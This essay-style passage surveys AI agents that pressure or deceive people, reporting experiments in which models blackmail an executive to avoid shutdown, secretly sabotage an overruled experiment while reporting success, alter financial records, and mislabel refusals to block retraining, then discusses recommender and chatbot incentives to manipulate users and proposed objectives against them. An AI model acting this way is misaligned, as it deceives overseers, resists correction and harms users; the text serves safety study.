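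The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents did what they were asked, and that the word "rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Both can be right, because AISI created the conditions but the agent still chose deception from many possible actions.

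Under the formal test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the agent probably intended to obtain approval, because it would have had no use for an invented engineer if the maintainer had been certain to accept the code. That conclusion holds even if the agent thought the maintainer was a character in a test. Whether it intended to deceive a real person depends on what it had concluded about its situation.

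### Threats, offers and arguments

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out an influential account of coercion in a 1969 essay. Roughly, one person coerces another if they threaten a consequence to get the other person to do something, the threat makes refusing much less attractive, and the other person complies at least partly to avoid the consequence.

Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing the proposed consequence with the normal or expected course of events. A threat would make the other person worse off than that for refusing, and an offer would make them better off for agreeing. An argument gives reasons without proposing any reward or penalty. Suppose a manager is about to replace an AI agent, which could send her one of three messages:

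- **Argument:** the new system can't read the company's old files, so the replacement should wait.
- **Offer:** if she keeps the agent until Friday, it will also do next month's accounts.
- **Threat:** if she goes ahead, it will tell her husband about her affair.

The offer becomes a threat if next month's accounts are already part of the agent's job, because the manager could then expect to get them anyway. People can also disagree about the baseline. When an Andon Labs employee told Claudius that a colleague it claimed to have spoken to did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. This was a threat in Nozick's sense if Andon Labs could normally expect to keep the work and Claudius meant it as a condition. But a customer is usually free to change suppliers, and most people would call what Claudius did ordinary bargaining.

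MJ Rathbun's post is also hard to classify, because the agent had already published the attack and did not announce a future penalty. The post works as a threat only if Shambaugh or other maintainers expect more attacks after further rejections. Either way, Shambaugh did not comply, so on Nozick's account the agent did not coerce him. The agent in AISI's test relied on deception, using false statements and a false witness.

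### Blackmail and disobedience in simulations

The clearest examples of AI agents threatening people come from experiments with fictional companies. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models had access to company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

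Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They tested newer models in other situations, with an AI model playing all the human characters. Three of these concerned who would give way:

- **Overruled objection:** The agent works for an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader has told it that the decision is final.
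- **Dishonest founder:** A man closing his company asks the agent to alter records that reveal a $35,000 payment to himself.
- **Misleading safety claim:** The agent finds evidence that its company is overstating a model's safety, and management tells it to drop the matter.

The table shows how many runs out of 20 ended in each outcome.

| Model | Secretly interfered with the experiment | Interfered without permission but told the team | Altered the founder's records | Leaked confidential information |
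|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
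| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

These counts are imprecise because they come from only 20 runs. Three leaks in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 36%, and no leaks with a rate of up to 16%. The researchers developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, so the table is not a fair ranking. But it does suggest that a model can resist a dishonest user without often overriding a legitimate instruction, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had fairly low counts in both of those scenarios.

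Secret interference puts no pressure on the project leader. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when she asked direct questions. Her decision formally stood, but the agent had stopped it from taking effect. An open refusal would have let her answer the objection, find someone else to do the work or change her mind.

The founder's scenario shows how people can wear down an agent. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure the company's lawyer had not approved, left the payment out of a reply to an investor who questioned it, and then altered the record. It refused only when the founder asked it to make the minutes imply that the board had approved the payment. In another run, GPT-5.4 refused at first but gave in when he claimed the matter was resolved. Claudius similarly abandoned its plan to end discounts after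 further requests.

Agents can also press people without threats or lies. In one run of the third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders, so it turned to Jenny, a hesitant junior researcher. It gave her the evidence, told her outside experts were relying on the misleading result, and offered her every document it had if she decided to act. It also warned her about the risks and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. She eventually posted a question it had helped write. On Nozick's account this was an offer combined with arguments, but it still helped push a frightened employee towards a serious risk.

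The table's last column leaves out such cases because Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to detect pressure that builds up through individually reasonable messages. A model played Jenny, so the run shows what an agent may attempt but not whether a real employee would have agreed.

AI models asked to check for disobedience may also mislabel it when their labels affect training. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions said that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases. When they said that the "compliant" label would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label in 3%. In the first condition, models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1 to 14% of cases,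 though the refusals they labeled may have reflected values specific to Claude. Adding an option to decline reduced Claude Opus 4.8's wrong labels to 17%. An overseer can respond to an open refusal to label, but has no reason to question a label that looks normal.

### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Critics often object that these experiments provide little evidence about how real agents behave. The researchers give the model a secret, a motive and a means of using it, remove most of its other options, and keep adjusting the story until the model misbehaves. The model may also recognise the story as a test and behave as the plot seems to require.

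Lynch and colleagues accept much of this. They were deliberately searching for failures, and they present their rates as rough estimates for particular scenarios. They reply that an example of an agent deceiving its operator gives developers something specific to measure and prevent, even if nobody knows how common such deception is. The objection has also been weaker since the events of 2026, because nobody wrote the matplotlib dispute or the AISI incident as a story about an agent turning on a maintainer, although people's choices contributed to both.

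A model may behave better when it suspects a test. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite later work in which researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7%. A low blackmail rate in a simulation may therefore understate how often a model would attempt blackmail in a real situation.

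In the overruled-objection scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. The model secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to show that mentioning a test was linked to any difference in behavior. The simulations are good evidence that models can produce threats and sabotage without being asked to, but poor evidence of how often deployed agents will do so.

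### What unsuccessful pressure costs

Shambaugh and the maintainer in the AISI case both refused, but refusing took work. Demir had to recheck an accusation that was correct. Shambaugh had to explain to strangers why he had closed a minor request, and he points out that refuting a claim takes far more effort than making one. An agent can write another post in minutes, while most maintainers are volunteers with limited time.

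An agent can also raise its chance of success by approaching more people. Suppose it has a 2% chance of persuading any one maintainer to accept harmful code. If it approaches 50 maintainers who decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This calculation doesn't apply to 50 attempts on the same person, who may become more suspicious or eventually give in from exhaustion. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

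People can wear down an agent in the same way. A customer who wanted a discount from Claudius could keep asking until one request succeeded. Anthropic's employees eventually got bored of asking, but an AI agent pressing a person may not stop until its operator shuts it down. Fixed rules can help because they leave less to gain from further argument. Claudius quoted more realistic prices once it had to check them first, and matplotlib's policy gave Shambaugh a reason to close the pull request without debating the code's merits with the agent.

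## Recommender systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender system is software that chooses which articles, videos or products to show each person. Its influence is usually harder to notice than that of an AI agent bargaining with a user. A news app that maximises clicks can learn what a reader already likes, but it can also change the reader to make them more likely to click. Nobody at the company has to plan this, because training favours any strategy that increases clicks.

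### Drawing what a system would gain by controlling

A causal influence diagram adds a system's choices and goals to an ordinary causal diagram. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for the score it maximises, and chance nodes for everything else. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that recommends how many calories to eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node that the app can't observe, so the app relies on another chance node, the step count from a fitness tracker.

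The diagram shows which information would help the app. The step count is useful because it reflects physical activity. An estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count would add nothing.

A similar check shows what a system might gain by controlling. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply it to a recommender that maximises clicks. An article affects clicks directly, since some articles are more tempting than others, and also by a longer route:

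article → reader's opinion → later clicks

A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to raise the system's score. Such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. The reader's later opinion is on such a path. The opinion the reader held before opening the app also affects clicks, but it is not on such a path because no article shown afterward can change it.

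An effect that is not on such a path is only a side effect, like the resignations caused by the chatbot that maximised its ratings. If an app keeps people up late but their tiredness doesn't affect clicks, the app gains nothing by tiring them out.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because a change of opinion might leave clicks the same. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is or which opinions would bring the most clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that strong emotions might bring the most, if emotional readers are easier to predict.

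The analysis describes a system that maximises its score perfectly. A real system might never discover the strategy, though at least one has in simulation. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study by Evans and colleagues in which an algorithm learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones catering to the polarisation would succeed more reliably. The study shows that ordinary training can produce this strategy when users are easy to polarise, but because its users were simulated, it doesn't show how easily real readers can be polarised.

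### Scoring an article as if the reader had not changed

Suppose a news app can open with a neutral article or a polarising one. The polarising article gets slightly fewer clicks now, but it changes the reader's opinions so that they are much more likely to click later. The table gives the expected number of clicks.

| Article | Clicks now | Later clicks | Ordinary score | Later clicks if the reader had not changed | Path-specific score |
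|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An app that maximises total clicks chooses the polarising article, which gets 1.3 clicks to the neutral article's 1.0. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose an objective that leaves out whatever the system gains by changing the reader. It counts later clicks as if the reader's opinions had stayed the same, so the neutral article scores higher, at 1.0 to 0.9.

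In general, write a for the action under consideration and ā for a default action. Z is the part of the world that the system should not use as a means, and Z(a) is the value it would take after action a. U is the total score. The two objectives are then

ordinary: choose a to maximise the expected value of U(a, Z(a))

path-specific: choose a to maximise the expected value of U(a, Z(ā))

In the example, ā is the neutral article and Z is the reader's opinion. The action still affects the score in every way except through that opinion. Suppose an in-depth report also gets only 0.4 clicks now, but readers value it and come back more often, which raises later clicks to 0.8 without changing anyone's opinions. The path-specific objective scores the report at 1.2, so the system chooses it. A system that maximized only immediate clicks would choose the neutral article.

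Farquhar and colleagues call Z the delicate part of the state. It is hard to say what value it should have, and deliberate action can easily make it worse. For example, a company could try to penalise its app for producing bad political opinions, but someone would have to write down which opinions are bad. A trading system's designers, by contrast, may know exactly which market price they want, but deliberately moving the price could be illegal.

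In a toy example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific robot, with the person's position as the delicate state, plans as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. By the same logic, a path-specific news app would not make readers partisan to get more clicks, but it would still serve partisan articles to readers who were already partisan.

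### Removing the incentive does not remove the influence

If the polarising article gets 0.6 clicks straight away instead of 0.4, its path-specific score rises to 1.1 and the app chooses it. The reader ends up just as polarised as before, although the app no longer gains from the polarisation.

Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to pursue their loyalty. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in preferences, with little effect on loyalty and no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the system recommended articles at random. Accurate recommendations increased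 the drift, because a system that correctly identifies a user's favourite subject keeps recommending it.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but withstands random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and encounter influences from many directions. That is less plausible for someone who gets most of their news from one app. If the articles that interest readers most also happen to radicalise them, the app will radicalise readers even without an incentive to do so.

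### Choosing the baseline and drawing the right diagram

To compute the path-specific score, designers also have to choose a baseline for how the reader's opinions would have developed otherwise. They can simulate opinions under a trusted alternative, such as random recommendations, assume a simple rule for how opinions usually develop, or hold opinions fixed at their current value. The baseline must not depend on the action they are scoring, or the incentive to change the reader's opinions returns.

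The choice of baseline can change which article scores higher. Suppose each opening article also subscribes the reader to a channel. The neutral article's channel will get 0.5 later clicks whatever the reader's opinions. The polarising article's channel will get 0.9 from a polarised reader and 0.3 from anyone else. If the baseline is a reader whose opinions don't change, the neutral article scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.7. If the designers assume that the reader's friends would have polarised him anyway, the polarising article scores higher, by 1.3 to 1.0.

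Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a version that treats the reader's opinions as fixed. The company trains a separate model of what the reader likes and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than the clicks the recommender gets. The predictions have to reflect the reader's original opinions, so the researchers suggest training the model on how people respond to posts shown individually. The model will go out of date when a reader takes up gardening or changes his mind for good reasons. But if the company keeps updating it, the model will gradually learn the opinions that earlier recommendations helped to produce.

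A mistake in the diagram can leave an incentive in place. If the designers mark opinions as delicate but forget about mood, the app can still gain by frightening readers into checking the news every ten minutes. Experiments also can't determine the path-specific score without further assumptions, except for effects one step ahead, because nobody can observe how a reader would respond to the later consequences of an article while keeping the opinions he would have had without it. Designers can calculate the score in a simulation, but any error in the simulated reader affects the training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

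### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A system that only answers questions can gain in the same way if its answers affect what it is predicting. Everitt and colleagues used their diagrams to study this incentive. Suppose a forecasting system earns a point whenever it correctly predicts whether a bank will fail this month. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system doesn't forecast failure. If the system publicly forecasts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. A forecast of survival would be right 95% of the time and a forecast of failure 99% of the time, so the system earns more points on average by forecasting failure, even though the forecast would cause the bank to collapse in most cases.

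Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. Software seals a small random share of the forecasts so that nobody can read them, and the system is scored only on those. A sealed forecast can't start a run on the bank, so a forecast of failure would be right only 5% of the time, and the system scores better by predicting survival. Like the path-specific objective, this prevents the output from affecting the score through people's reactions.

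Unlike a path-specific objective for a recommender, sealing some answers requires no simulated reader, because the sealed cases show what happens when nobody reads the answer. But the sealed answers are useless to whoever asked for them, and the published ones predict only what would happen if nobody read them. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to act on the answer. If the system correctly forecasts that a bank will fail if nobody warns it, a regulator who reads the forecast may prevent the failure.

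### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Chatbot companies can also train directly on their users' ratings, which cost less than ratings from paid evaluators and reflect what keeps customers happy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested where this could lead, using simulated users and a small version of Llama 3. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to the users, a language model supplied their approval or disapproval, and the researchers adjusted the chatbot to earn more approval.

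The model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The researchers used four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking travel, with a faulty booking tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
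| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Only some of these settings reward the chatbot for changing the user. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation had a single exchange, and the chatbot earned approval by supporting what the user already wanted or believed. The advice setting is closer to the recommender, because users were unsure what to do and the chatbot earned better ratings later if it first pushed them into a harmful choice. The researchers call that setup unrealistic because the simulated users always had a good experience when they took the risk.

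In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement instead, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others sound advice.

A example with invented ratings shows why encouraging only susceptible users can raise a chatbot's average rating, and why a company might miss it. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible rate encouragement at 0.9 and sound advice at 0.3, while everyone else rates encouragement at 0.2 and sound advice at 0.8. A chatbot that encourages everyone averages 0.214, one that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.790, and one that encourages only the 2% averages 0.802. The last two averages differ by only 0.012, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

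The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

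The targeting may have been easier than it would be with real people, because the researchers told a language model to write a background for each user implying that the person was independent, or that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. A real user may give fewer clues in one message, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversations could have many more. The experiment also assumes that some people approve of harmful replies, and doesn't show how many do.

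Later evidence made that assumption more plausible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward's check on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found above-average approval for Claude conversations with disempowerment potential. Neither case shows a deployed chatbot learning to single out susceptible users, which has been shown only in a simulation with a small 2024 model.

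### Which version of a changing person should count

Even a company that wanted only to satisfy its users would have to decide which version of a person to satisfy, as with Alice and her diet. Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, whose app can expose him to conspiracy theories. He does not want this and scores the first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the app stops, he returns to his original views.

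Suppose that showing Bob nothing scores 0. An app that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives in each round will make him a believer, because doing so gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds. The original Bob would want the app never to do this, but once he believes he would want it to continue, so no policy is best by both standards.

The table shows what each of the eight rules in the paper would do if Bob started with his original views.

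| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Becomes a believer if the app plans three or more rounds ahead | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Becomes a believer, even over one round | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Left alone | Would keep a Bob who started as a believer from changing |
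| Natural shifts | That of the Bob who would have existed without the app | Left alone | Gives up on helping him improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the app may not alter how his preferences develop | Left alone | May leave the app little it can do |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for one round only | Left alone | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever Bob the designers consider right | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
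| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | That of every Bob who could exist | Left alone | One objection can block useful help |

The path-specific objective is closest to the natural-shifts rule. It works well for Bob, but judging by a person's original or natural preferences can go wrong in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will urge him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is. Becoming a poet changes his preferences, even though the assistant's objective gives it no reason to change them.

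Planning less far ahead does not reliably help either. Influencing users often lowers a system's score at first and raises it later, so a short-sighted system may not do it. If polarising a reader lost 2 clicks at first and gained 0.4 in every later round, it would produce a net gain only after more than five rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where a change in the user is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average score is higher afterwards than it could be without it. But a misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the app less tomorrow, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one reason why YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

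The last rule in the table takes a different approach, because it permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. A policy passes if, for every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

expected score of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing, judged by θ

The system picks a passing policy that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. A language course could pass if the person would endorse it both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker. Only doing nothing passes in Bob's case, and the same may be true wherever a person's possible selves disagree strongly. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a news app, which has to put some article at the top of the page.

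No rule based only on the scores can tell good influence from bad. Suppose instead that Bob's app nags him to exercise. He hates it at first, comes to love it, and goes back to hating it whenever the app stops. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would approve of the nagging. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid judging which changes are legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

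### Letting people and AI adapt to each other

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat changes in people as a problem to avoid. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and argue that AI systems should fit human values, while people should learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. They call the second part "aligning humans to AI", and it gives people an active role in spotting and stopping harmful behaviour rather than asking them to obey. They also expect people's values to develop as they use the technology.

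Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, try to set a numerical limit on how far each side may change. In their main experiment, a simulated person could see a whole map and an AI could see only the squares around it. They exchanged short messages to guide the AI to a goal, and training adjusted both sides. Each had a budget for how far its behaviour could move from where it started, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The training objective included a penalty of

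λ × max(0, KL divergence from original behaviour − budget)

and λ increased for as long as a side exceeded its budget. The limit is therefore a growing pressure to stay within the budget rather than an absolute barrier.

If a reader picks a political article half the time and an app raises this to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02. If the app raises it to 80%, the divergence is about 0.19. With a budget of 0.1, the system would incur a penalty only for the larger change. Unlike a path-specific objective, a limit like this applies to side effects as well as to changes that the system gains from. But it measures only the size of a change. Going from 50% to 20% also gives 0.19, and the penalty is the same for a reader who has learned something useful as for one whom the app has misled, if their behaviour has changed equally.

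Li and Song report that the pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both sides adapted and 70.3% when only the AI did. The one-sided version also lacked several components, including a simulated instructor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mutual adaptation. The results are also puzzling because the best variant of their own system that they tested succeeded only 15.6% of the time, and Li and Song don't explain the gap in the main text.

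No real person took part in the navigation task, and each attempt lasted at most 80 steps. The researchers accept that how much an AI should be allowed to change human thinking needs wider discussion. Even a well-chosen budget would depend on its starting point. If a company reset the reader's "original" behaviour every month, the app could move it from 50% to 60% in the first month, to 70% in the second and to 80% in the third without ever exceeding a budget of 0.1.
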